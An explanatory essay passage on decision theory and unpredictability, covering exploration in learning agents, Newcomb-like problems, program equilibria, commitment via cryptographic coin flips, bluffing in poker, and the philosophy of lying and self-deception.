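The main objection to epsilon-exploration is that it shows only what happens when the agent acts unexpectedly. This matters whenever payoffs depend on predictions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1 million in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gives \$1,000 more than taking it alone, but agents that the predictor expects to take one box end up much richer. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational.

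Garrabrant's version keeps the \$5 and \$10 options but adds a large reward for being predicted to take \$5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. Suppose the reward is \$100 times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking \$5, and the agent explores 1 percent of the time.

| What the agent usually takes | Predicted probability of \$5 | Payoff for taking \$5 | Payoff for taking \$10 |
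|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | 99% | \$104 | \$109 |
| \$10 | 1% | \$6 | \$11 |

The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change the reward. In both rows, taking \$10 pays \$5 more. The agent therefore learns to take \$10 and usually gets \$11, when it could have gotten \$104.

A similar agent learns to defect in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict the agent's exploratory defections, so those defections earn high rewards. The agent then defects more often, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

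The agent's data accurately record what taking \$10 earns on a given day, but the agent needs to know what it would earn if it were the kind of agent that takes \$5. A more powerful predictor that could foresee every exploration would remove this difficulty. Taking \$5 would then earn \$105 and taking \$10 would earn \$10, so the agent would learn to take \$5.

### Predictable exploration

In *Predictable Exploration*, Abram Demski suggests that the agent should explore in a way others can predict, so that it could find out what happens when it reliably takes an action. The obvious method is to explore on an easily computed schedule, but this also lets the agent predict its own exploration. On all other days it is certain that it won't take the neglected action, so the 5-and-10 problem returns.

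Demski's solution is to have the agent decide using an earlier state of the market, which has had less time to run. The early market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the agent still learns about both actions. But other agents that run the market for longer can predict when it will explore. In Garrabrant's example, a predictor with the full market would predict when the agent was about to explore. Taking \$5 would then earn about \$105 and taking \$10 would earn about \$10, so the agent would learn to take \$5.

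This works for Newcomb's problem but not for games where being predictable is a weakness. An agent that explores cooperation predictably in the prisoner's dilemma encourages its opponent to defect, so it learns that cooperation leads to poor results. Demski therefore has the agent explore policies instead of single actions. Each policy turns a prediction about the other player into a probability for the agent's own action. The agent uses the early market to choose the policy, then the full market to make the prediction.

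Demski describes a policy called NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. Two NicerBots that predict each other correctly must both cooperate with certainty, because at any lower probability each would have to be more likely to cooperate than the other. An opponent who sees that the agent will play NicerBot also has a reason to cooperate, since doing so makes the agent more likely to cooperate. In Matching Pennies, the agent could predictably choose the policy of tossing a coin, and the opponent still couldn't predict its move.

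Demski points out several weaknesses in the proposal. Simpler agents based on logical inductors would defect against NicerBot anyway. A shrewd opponent might also defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy. The early market has to be old enough to choose sensibly, and Demski has no definition of "sensibly." The proposal does show, however, that the agent's choice needs to be unpredictable only to the early market that makes it. The choice can be predictable to both the predictor and the agent's later market.

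### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, discussed earlier for repeated games, means acting on a randomly drawn hypothesis, with no separate exploration rule. Suppose an agent in the 5-and-10 problem gives a 1 percent probability to the hypothesis that taking \$10 pays \$10, and 99 percent to the hypothesis that it pays nothing. The agent draws the first hypothesis about once in a hundred rounds. When it does, it takes the \$10, sees the result and never goes back to \$5. If it gave that hypothesis a probability of zero, it would never take the \$10. The agent is uncertain about its own action only because it is uncertain about the world, so it stops being uncertain about its action once it knows what the \$10 pays.

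A puzzle called Troll Bridge shows why the lack of a separate rule might matter. An agent gets 0.5 for staying put and 1 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses just to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that crosses only when exploring therefore gets 0 every time it crosses, and concludes that crossing is a bad idea. *Musings on Exploration* calls the puzzle unfair because it punishes the experiments that learning depends on. It suggests that Thompson sampling avoids this problem, since the agent always crosses for the same kind of reason. But a reader objected that Thompson sampling still randomizes, so the troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the action the agent ranked highest. The post's author accepted this objection.

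### Learning without a coin

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that explores without randomness. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward for it. Each hypothesis also has an account, which receives a small allowance every round. The hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is less. The agent takes the action recommended by the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

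The table applies this to the 5-and-10 problem, where taking \$5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking \$10 gives 1. Each option has one hypothesis that recommends it and promises its true reward. Both hypotheses start with nothing. At the end of round *n*, the \$5 hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/*n* and the \$10 hypothesis receives 1/(4*n*), which puts the better hypothesis at a disadvantage.

| Round | Bid for \$5 | Bid for \$10 | Choice |
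|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | \$5 (tie) |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | \$5 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.375 | \$5 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.458 | \$5 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.521 | \$10 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 1.000 | \$10 |

In round 5, the \$10 hypothesis can finally outbid its rival. It pays 0.521 and receives a reward of 1. It then has enough money to bid the full reward it promises in every later round, so the agent keeps taking the \$10.

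The rich trader has no equivalent here. A hypothesis can make promises only about the action it recommends, so it can't bet on what another action would have led to. To win an auction, it has to outbid the others, and the agent then tests its promise.

The agent keeps testing hypotheses that promise too much, but less and less often. Suppose \$10 is worth only 0.9, and a third hypothesis recommends \$5 while promising a reward of 1. If its allowance in round *n* is 1/(9*n*), this hypothesis can first outbid the \$10 hypothesis around round 1,850. It loses 0.4 in that test and can't outbid the \$10 hypothesis again until the round number is about 37 times as large.

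These agents are often unpredictable, but only as a side effect. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in time to bid, it could always recommend a different action and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would have to keep testing it but never could, because testing a hypothesis means doing what it recommends. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no hypothesis on the list can compute all the agent's choices, as long as the agent's estimate of its reward is below the maximum infinitely often. In the table, the estimate reaches the maximum and stays there, so the theorem doesn't apply and the agent becomes completely predictable. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses.

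In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box if doing so guarantees the \$1 million. That guarantee requires a predictor that can foresee the agent's tests. With Garrabrant's weaker predictor, taking one box doesn't guarantee the money.

Oesterheld and colleagues also argue against requiring agents to randomize. A common reason for randomizing is to minimize regret, the difference between the best available reward and the reward the agent actually gets. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimizing regret means earning as little as possible. If the agent takes the first of two options with probability *p*, that option is worth 1/4 + *p*/2, and the other is worth *p*/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, while one that never takes it earns only 0.25 but has no regret. They accept that real programs can almost always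 randomize, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it.

### Is a varied record enough?

The auction agent learns from a record of varied choices, but exploration might not need to be unpredictable to produce one. The simplest alternative is a fixed schedule, such as taking \$10 on every hundredth day. This doesn't help the agent that uses a logical inductor. The schedule is predictable, so the rich trader bets against \$10 only on the other 99 days, when the agent is certain to take \$5. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't require beliefs about those days to match what happened on the hundredth. But an agent that assumed all days were alike would learn the truth from taking \$10 once.

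How much an agent has to explore therefore depends on how far it can generalize. *Musings on Exploration* argues that an agent could learn the dangers of launching a nuclear arsenal from much smaller tests. A reader of that post suggests that a large agent could simulate slightly simpler versions of itself and learn from their exploration. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party. In all these cases, an agent can learn about an action without being uncertain whether it will take that action itself.

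However, a varied record can mislead if the choices depended on the circumstances. Someone who carries an umbrella only on rainy days will find that umbrellas go with wet shoes. Tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to carry it would solve this, because the coin is unrelated to the weather. This would work just as well if the person had made all the tosses a year in advance and memorized the results. The choice has to be independent of whatever else affects the outcome, but the person making it may know it beforehand.

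Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem about gambles has a similar condition. Their agent learns to do at least as well as a gamble's average payoff if the payoffs are random to any program with the agent's computing time. Otherwise, the agent might happen to test the gamble only on days when it pays badly. The theorem doesn't require the agent's own choices to be unpredictable to it. Newcomb's problem violates the condition in a different way, because the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. The agent can't learn what a foreseen choice would earn from choices the predictor didn't foresee, however varied they are.

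## Can an agent commit itself if it cannot predict what it will do?

An agent can commit itself without predicting what it will do, but something must hold it to its choice. Committing means giving up the freedom to choose differently later. An agent may want to do this because people and programs often need to rely on one another's choices. In Newcomb's problem, too, an agent earns more if a predictor can foresee that it will take one box. The pi program can commit itself by publishing its rule and handing the steering to a machine that will apply it, even though nobody has calculated the resulting direction yet.

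An agent can also commit to a lottery, such as going left with a probability of 70 percent. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, consider this a realistic model of AI systems. Anyone with a system's source code can at least estimate its policy, meaning the odds of each action, by running the code many times. They still can't predict individual actions, because the system picks each one pseudorandomly.

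### A game with public odds

Suppose two players, Row and Column, each show heads or tails. Column pays Row \$3 if both show heads, \$1 if both show tails, and nothing otherwise. If Column can predict what Row will show, Column shows the opposite and Row gets nothing.

If Row shows heads with probability *p*, it wins an average of 3*p* when Column shows heads and 1 − *p* when Column shows tails. A Column that knows *p* shows whichever side gives Row the smaller average.

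| Row's probability of heads | Row's average if Column shows heads | Row's average if Column shows tails | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | \$0 | \$1.00 | \$0 |
| 1/4 | \$0.75 | \$0.75 | \$0.75 |
| 1/2 | \$1.50 | \$0.50 | \$0.50 |
| 1 | \$3.00 | \$0 | \$0 |

Row does best by showing heads only a quarter of the time, although heads can win three times as much as tails. If Row showed heads more often, Column would always show tails.

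Column's best probability of showing heads is also one in four. Row then averages 75 cents whichever side it shows, so foreseeing the result of its draw gives Row no reason to draw again. As with the penalty kick, the draw has to stay hidden only from the opponent.

Row also loses nothing by announcing its odds, because when one player's gain is the other's loss, the best lottery to commit to is the same as the equilibrium lottery (Conitzer 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*).

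### When the draw creates a temptation

Commitment makes a difference in another of Conitzer's games, where the players' interests partly overlap. The leader chooses Up or Down and the follower chooses Left or Right. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up earns the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does, so without a commitment the follower expects Up and chooses Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 2. The leader does even better by committing to play Up with 49 percent probability and Down with 51 percent. The follower still slightly prefers Right, so the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

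The follower must choose before learning the result of the draw. If the leader drew first and then publicly committed to the result, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average only 1.51.

A leader that knows it has drawn Down would rather play Up, which earns 3 instead of 2. A leader that doesn't know the draw would still prefer to skip the lottery and play Up. The follower can work this out, so announcing the lottery achieves nothing on its own. A penalty of more than 1 for disobeying the draw would make the announcement believable.

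The follower also needs a way to check the odds. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds that in some games, the leader's advantage disappears when the follower is uncertain about the lottery. Suppose Conitzer's follower watches 100 earlier rounds and chooses Right only if the leader played Down in at least half of them. If the leader's true probability of Down is 51 percent, it has a 38 percent chance of playing Down fewer than 50 times, and its average payoff falls to about 1.7. Raising the probability to 60 percent cuts this risk to under 2 percent and gives the leader an average payoff of about 2.4.

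### Tossing for an unpleasant job

An agent's inability to predict its own draw matters more when two partners toss a coin to decide who does a costly job. Suppose the job is worth \$100 to each of them and costs whoever does it \$60. Before a fair toss, each partner expects to gain \$70. If one partner, Ann, tosses the coin and foresees that she will lose, the agreement is worth only \$40 to her, while a new toss would be worth \$70, so she wants to back out or toss again. If she can secretly toss again once after losing, she does the job a quarter of the time, and each further toss halves that.

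A program that can read the state of its own random number generator can get the result it wants without a second toss, by waiting until the next bit favors it before it suggests tossing. Its partner, Ben, would be safer with a program that can't predict itself, but he has no easy way to check that it can't.

A cryptographic commitment protects Ben even if Ann knows everything about her own generator. As in the shared coin described earlier, each partner supplies a bit. Ann fixes hers before seeing Ben's by publishing a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint computed with a one-way function.

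1. Ann picks 0 or 1 and a long random number, then publishes a hash of the two together.
2. Ben announces 0 or 1.
3. Ann reveals her bit and her random number, and Ben checks that they produce the published hash.
4. Ann does the job if the bits match, and Ben does it if they differ.

Without the random number, Ben could hash 0 and 1 himself and see which result matched Ann's. Ann can't change her bit later, because she would have to find another random number that gave the same hash with the other bit.

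*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a similar method for a divorced couple in different cities deciding who gets the car. We can illustrate it with the number 21, the product of the primes 3 and 7. Alice secretly picks 8, squares it, divides by 21 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 1. Four numbers below 21 give this remainder: 1, 8, 13 and 20. The Jacobi symbol, which is simple to calculate, is +1 for 1 and 20, and −1 for 8 and 13. Bob cannot work out which symbol Alice's number has, however much he computes, so he guesses, and the coin lands heads if he is right.

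Alice then reveals the 8. To cheat, she would need to know 1 or 20, and either would let her factor 21, since 8 − 1 = 7 and 20 − 8 = 12, which shares the factor 3 with 21. With large enough primes, finding those factors is infeasible. Blum used a 160-digit product, but computers have since factored longer numbers, so a modern version would need larger primes.

Neither method stops the losing party from quitting. Alice learns the result before Bob does, and could pretend that his guess never arrived. Blum therefore has the parties sign their messages, so that a judge can make them finish.

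Blum's coin also lets Alice keep the result secret and prove it later, which is what Conitzer's leader needs. Seven flips give a number from 0 to 127, and the leader could play Up if the number is below 62, which has a probability of about 48 percent. After both players have moved, the leader reveals the flips. The follower can then check that the leader obeyed the draw, without estimating the odds from earlier rounds.

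### When a partner needs to predict the agent

An agent can lose a whole deal by being slightly too unpredictable. Suppose a supplier must spend \$80 to prepare an order and receives \$100 only if the customer keeps its promise to buy. The supplier should accept the order only if the customer is more than 80 percent likely to keep that promise. If a customer keeps a random 70 percent of its promises, the supplier will refuse all its orders.

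Unpredictability is also costly in a prisoner's dilemma against a partner who imitates or simulates the agent. Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, interviews the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, who describes a version in which each player either defects by taking \$1 or cooperates by giving the other player \$3. If the partner gives with the same probability *p* as the agent, the agent receives an average of

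3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* dollars.

It gets \$3 if it always gives, \$2 if it tosses a coin and \$1 if it always takes.

Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to give. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice would cause, and the choice can't affect a partner who decides separately. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Soares and Levinstein defend an alternative called functional decision theory. An agent using it considers what would happen if its decision procedure produced a different choice in both itself and its partner, so it cooperates with a psychological twin. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that defecting is correct when neither player knows much about how the other decides.

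### Programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code, which shows exactly how that program decides, before choosing. If no player could do better by submitting a different program, the programs form a program equilibrium. In the simplest cooperative equilibrium, both players submit CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Against CliqueBot, any other program gets at most \$1, while a copy of CliqueBot gets \$3. But if one copy has an extra space in its code, the two CliqueBots defect against each other.

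FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, rather than waiting forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate." If it were provable, both would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. The theorem therefore implies that a proof exists, and both FairBots cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) emphasizes that the FairBots don't need to be copies of each other, and that no opponent can exploit them.

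FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that such a proof may be impossible when the opponent is a large neural network. FairBot also cannot prove this if the opponent's choice depends on a secret seed, so an agent that hides its choice this way loses FairBot's cooperation.

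A program could avoid proofs by simulating its opponent and copying its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise simulate its opponent and copy the result. When two of these programs meet, each program in the chain of simulations has a chance *ε* of ending it, so they run (1 − *ε*)/*ε* simulations on average, or 99 if *ε* is 1 percent. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. Anyone can therefore predict that both programs will cooperate, even though the number of simulations is unpredictable.

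An opponent can't gain by cooperating slightly less. If it gives with probability *q* in Oesterheld's dollar game, the program gives with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*, and the opponent's average payoff is

1 + 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*q*.

With *ε* at 1 percent, this is \$1.03 for always taking and \$3 for always giving. NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more than it expects its opponent to, is easier to exploit. If it adds 1 percentage point, an opponent can give 99 percent of the time, still receive \$3 every time, and average \$3.01. As *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* notes, NicerBot therefore isn't a best response to itself.

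With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If *ε* is 1 percent, each simulation starts 1.98 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by giving all the programs the same random sequence, which determines how many levels of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives the sequence with some of its first entries removed, so it runs fewer levels and can't detect that it is being simulated. Private randomness makes cooperation harder, and their programs can punish others for using it. They also prove that without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve every outcome that programs comparing source code can.

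### Buying a coin to escape Death

A predictor can also be an enemy, as in the Death in Damascus problem. Death tells a traveler in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death, whose predictions are always right, has already predicted whether the traveler will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will go to that city. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the traveler values survival at \$1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs \$1.

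Causal decision theory gives unstable advice here. If the traveler is 90 percent sure of staying, Death is probably in Damascus, so staying is worth \$100 and fleeing \$899. But as the traveler becomes more likely to flee, Aleppo starts to look more dangerous. The two options are equally good when the probability *s* of staying satisfies

1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,000*s* − 1,

which gives *s* = 50.05 percent. Soares and Levinstein suppose that the traveler then tosses a mental coin with these odds. The traveler can't see any pattern in the coin, but Death can predict it. The traveler always dies, and sometimes pays \$1 to do so in Aleppo.

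In the 2014 paper "Dicing with Death," the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a coin that even Death can't predict. In Soares and Levinstein's version of this problem, the coin costs \$1 and travel is free. Buying the coin gives the traveler an even chance of survival, worth \$499 after the fee, while not buying it means certain death. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) mocks the traveler who refuses it for preferring to "take my chances with certain death," but causal decision theory appears to advise refusing. Wherever the traveler thinks Death is, the values of staying and fleeing add up to \$1,000, so at least one of them must be worth \$500 or more. The coin is worth their average minus \$1, which is \$499.

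A blog post with the same title as Ahmed's, *Dicing with death*, argues in reply that the right choice depends on what Death can predict. An undecided traveler must break the tie somehow, and the tie-breaker might be as unpredictable as a coin. The table shows the average payoffs when both cities are equally likely and the coin costs \$1.

| What Death can predict | Stay undecided and let the tie break itself | Buy the coin |
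|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | \$500 | \$499 |
| Only the coin | \$500 | −\$1 |
| Only the tie-break | \$0 | \$499 |
| Both | \$0 | −\$1 |

The coin is worth buying only if Death can predict the traveler but not the coin. It doesn't matter whether the traveler can predict the tie-break. If Death predicts the traveler correctly with probability *a*, the coin raises the chance of survival from 1 − *a* to one half, which is worth 1,000(*a* − ½) dollars. That is \$490 for a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time and \$10 for one who is right 51 percent of the time.

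*Dicing with death* argues that causal decision theory may have no stable answer in Ahmed's case. A traveler certain to toss the coin thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo seems just as safe and saves the fee. But a traveler who decides to go straight to Aleppo should expect Death there. The post still ranks tossing the coin as the best of the unstable options. Yucheng Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory more strongly, arguing that the case needs an explanation of how Death predicts so well, and that plausible explanations weaken the case for buying the coin.

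The predictor may work by simulating the agent. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example in which an agent may pay \$1 to take one of two boxes. The predictor has simulated the agent and put \$3 in the box that the simulated agent didn't take. If the agent and its simulation toss separate coins, they choose different boxes half the time, and the agent makes an average profit of 50 cents. If they can't randomize independently, the best policy is to take neither box. For example, if the predictor has copied the seed of the agent's pseudorandom generator, both choose the same box, and the agent loses its dollar every time it takes one.

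### Choosing when to be predictable

A reader's comment on *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent should link its behavior to others' predictions when this helps and break the link when it hurts. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could follow a policy that its partner can easily work out. Against Death, or in Matching Pennies, it could use an unpredictable process or act against any prediction it can find. The commenter admits that the agent would still need to know the consequences of each kind of link.

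Learning this from experience is difficult. Bell and colleagues study reinforcement learners, programs that estimate the reward for each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the agent's odds of choosing each city and picks a city at random with the same odds. An agent that stays with probability *p* therefore survives with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½. A learner that always chooses its current favorite except when exploring can't settle on this policy. If it explores 1 percent of the time, it survives about 2 percent of the time. Visiting both cities equally often by switching favorites wouldn't help, because Death would know its current favorite.

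Some other learners do learn to choose evenly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their odds, so they can find the right policy when predictability hurts them. But they can't find it in Newcomb's problem, where predictability would help. Bell and colleagues show that if these learners settle on any policy there while continuing to explore, it must be taking both boxes.

Trying to be unpredictable can also backfire. A commenter on *Diagonalization*, a post about facing opponents who can predict you, warns that an opponent who fully understands an agent will have planned for its erratic actions too. The commenter suggests using a small set of familiar actions, so the opponent has fewer to exploit.

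Staying predictable may require an agent to think less. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing time than the agent and fills the closed box only if it can prove that the agent will take that box alone. If the agent thinks for too long, the predictor can't follow its reasoning and leaves the box empty. According to another comment on *Predictable Exploration*, an agent that relies on proofs must stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but only after confirming that the predictor's proofs are reliable. The commenter thinks probably no moment meets both conditions. An agent with a logical inductor is more likely to have such a moment, because it can learn to trust a predictor that uses stronger logic than its own.

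## Does not knowing its own next move make an agent a better deceiver or a less reliable witness?

An agent that hasn't decided on its next move can't reveal it, which helps against an opponent who gains by learning it early. The agent can truthfully tell others the odds of each move, but if it says "I will" or "I won't," it may be sincere and still turn out to be wrong.

Schelling (1959) explains in *Randomization of threats and promises* that players in games of pure conflict randomize to keep an opponent from working out how they will decide. But when the players' interests partly overlap, a player often wants the other side to anticipate its choice correctly.

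### A bluff with no plan behind it

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, analyze a simple game that shows how much a leaked decision can cost. The pot holds \$100. One player, the bettor, looks at a card that wins 40 percent of the time, then checks or bets \$100. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the other player, the caller, can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the \$100, in which case the better hand takes everything. The caller knows the 40 percent figure but can't see the card.

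The bettor should always bet with a winning card. A bet with a losing card is a bluff, which works only if the caller folds. A call risks \$100 to win \$200, so if one bet in three is a bluff, it gains on average

⅓ × 200 − ⅔ × 100 = 0 dollars.

The caller is then indifferent between calling and folding. Out of 100 hands, the bettor has 40 winning cards and 60 losing ones, so it should bluff with 20 of the 60. It could roll a die whenever it has a losing card and bluff on a 1 or a 2.

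The table shows the bettor's average winnings per hand, less any lost bets, against a caller who knows how often it bluffs.

| Bluffs with a losing card | Share of bets that are bluffs | Caller's best reply | Bettor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | fold | \$40 |
| One time in three | 33% | either | \$60 |
| Always | 60% | call | \$20 |

Now suppose the bettor rolls the die before looking at the card, and the caller can read the result in the bettor's face. If the bettor plans to bluff, the caller calls and the bettor averages \$20. If it doesn't, the caller folds and the bettor averages \$40. The average across both cases is about \$33, which is worse than never bluffing. If the bettor instead rolls at the moment of betting, it has no plan for the caller to read beforehand, and its average returns to \$60.

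The late roll protects the bettor only until it bets. After that, the bettor knows whether it is bluffing, and the caller still has to respond. Ferguson and Ferguson describe "tells," the mannerisms and hesitations that players don't realize are giving away information. A caller who could spot every bluff this way would call only the bluffs, and the bettor would average \$20. The bettor could avoid tells about its card by not looking at it, but then it wouldn't know when to bet. It would do best to check every time, for an average of \$40.

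A longer game gives the bettor more decisions it can postpone. With two rounds of pot-sized bets, a bettor whose first bluff gets called should bluff again only two times in five. It can wait until the second round to decide at random whether to bluff again, so the caller can't learn that decision during the first.

The die helps the bettor when the caller may have found out the bettor's strategy. Without that risk, it gives no advantage against a caller who calls exactly half the time, since all three rows of the table earn \$60. Icard presents this as part of a general objection to randomizing: a player who has settled on probabilities for the opponent's reply can always do at least as well by picking a single action. But this assumes that the reply doesn't depend on the player's strategy. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, consider players who think the opponent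 may have found out their strategy. If the chance of this is *x*, never bluffing earns 60 − 20*x* dollars and always bluffing earns 60 − 40*x*. Rolling the die still earns \$60, so it is better whenever *x* is above zero.

Bluffing also partly hides the card. Van Otterloo's *The Value of Privacy* considers agents that want both to act on private information and to protect it, and uses entropy to measure how well they protect it. The bettor's card carries 0.97 bits of information. The bettor's action reveals all of that if it never bluffs, but only 0.42 bits on average if it bluffs one time in three.

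### Acting the same with and without a secret

In poker, what a player does with losing cards affects what it earns with winning ones. Bluffs earn nothing on average, but because the player bluffs, the opponent sometimes calls when the player has a winning card. Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, has the same structure, but the agent's choice involves no randomness.

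An agent can take \$5 or \$10. It knows a secret bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A predictor doesn't know the bit but can predict what the agent would do in either case. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward, say \$100, provided the predictor expects it to take the \$5 when the bit is 0.

| Choice if the bit is 0 | Choice if the bit is 1 | Payoff if 0 | Payoff if 1 | Average |
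|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$10 | \$10 | \$10 | \$10 | \$10.00 |
| \$5 | \$5 | \$5 | \$105 | \$55.00 |
| \$5 | \$10 | \$5 | \$110 | \$57.50 |

The third policy is best, but an agent that has already seen the bit has no reason to follow it. If the bit is 0, the agent cannot get the reward, so it prefers \$10 to \$5. If the bit is 1, the reward depends on what the agent would have done if the bit were 0, which it can no longer affect, so it again takes the \$10. It therefore averages only \$10.

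If the agent couldn't read the bit, taking \$5 would be worth \$55 on average and taking \$10 would be worth \$10, so it would take the \$5 every time. Not knowing the bit would make the agent much better off, even though its next move would be completely predictable.

Garrabrant's post compares this to keeping plausible deniability. Someone with nothing to hide may refuse to answer certain questions, despite the social consequences, so that the same refusal gives nothing away when they do have a secret. For example, a company that wants to keep merger negotiations secret has to say "no comment" even when there are none, because otherwise saying it would reveal the negotiations.

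A standard Bayesian agent could solve the problem by using its original probabilities to choose a policy before it learns the bit, then sticking to that policy. This approach is called updateless decision theory. An agent that expects to take the \$10 either way would also want to commit in advance to the better policy, so it would choose to replace its usual way of deciding.

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, so it can go back and work out which action would be best under the original set. This is harder for an agent that uses a logical inductor, because it has only its traders' changing prices and no original set to return to. Demski's proposal to choose policies with an earlier state of the market is a step toward a substitute for that original set.

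### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

Self-deception may also help people deceive others, and the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that it evolved for this reason. A seller who believes a faulty car is sound has no lie to hide, and the buyer may pick up the seller's confidence.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop the theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, arguing that self-deceivers avoid the signs of conscious lying, save mental effort, and may face milder punishment if caught. People who overrate themselves can also display unearned confidence, which brings social advantages.

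Von Hippel and Trivers argue that one person can be both deceiver and deceived because the mind is divided, for example between conscious and unconscious memories or attitudes. A person might unconsciously retain accurate information while consciously believing something else.

Much of the evidence concerns biased thinking, such as seeking out welcome news or remembering oneself too favorably. These biases are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that self-deception makes anyone more convincing. People might hold flattering beliefs because they are pleasant, and psychologists had mostly studied self-deception as serving a purpose within the person. Another objection is that people are poor at spotting lies. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, which von Hippel and Trivers cite, put average accuracy at about 54 percent, barely better than guessing. If ordinary lies usually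 succeed, people have less to gain from believing their own. But the experiments mostly involved strangers and low-stakes lies, so they may understate how often friends and relatives notice.

Self-deception can also harm the deceiver by creating false beliefs, which a random draw doesn't do. The seller who believes a faulty car is sound may drive it himself and be put at risk. A poker player who rolls a die to decide whether to bluff has no false beliefs about the card, the odds or the reason for betting.

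The two kinds of ignorance also differ in whether the agent already holds the missing information. A self-deceiver doesn't know their own motives or has lost conscious access to a fact, but the information may still be in their brain and affect what they do. An observer with enough access could find it. The program with a sealed forecast, described earlier, is similar, because one part holds an answer that another part can't read. But before the poker player rolls the die, no part of the player's mind contains the result.

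### When a false forecast is a lie

According to the most widely accepted definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but the comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him.

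Marsili writes in *Lying and Insincerity* that sincerity is "measured against the mind, not against the world." Someone who sincerely says "I will go left" and then goes right has therefore made a false prediction without lying.

This is less clear when the speaker is unsure. Suppose an agent says "I will go left" when its probability of doing so is 50 percent. Marsili compares several standards for insincerity. If a statement is insincere whenever the speaker doesn't believe it, the agent is insincere. Marsili favors a standard under which a statement is insincere if the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true, and the greater that confidence, the clearer the case of lying. By this standard, the agent is not insincere at 50 percent but would be at any lower probability. At 70 percent it is sincere, although it will be wrong three times out of ten.

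Unlike a forecast, a promise commits the speaker to an action. Marsili holds that people can lie by making promises, and argues elsewhere that insincerity should cover intentions as well as beliefs. An agent that promises to go left while intending to toss a coin is therefore insincere, even if it ends up going left.

An agent can also mislead people without saying anything it believes to be false. If it is 99 percent likely to go left and says only "I might go right," the statement is true but gives the wrong impression. Most philosophers would call this misleading rather than lying.

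### Checking a report of odds

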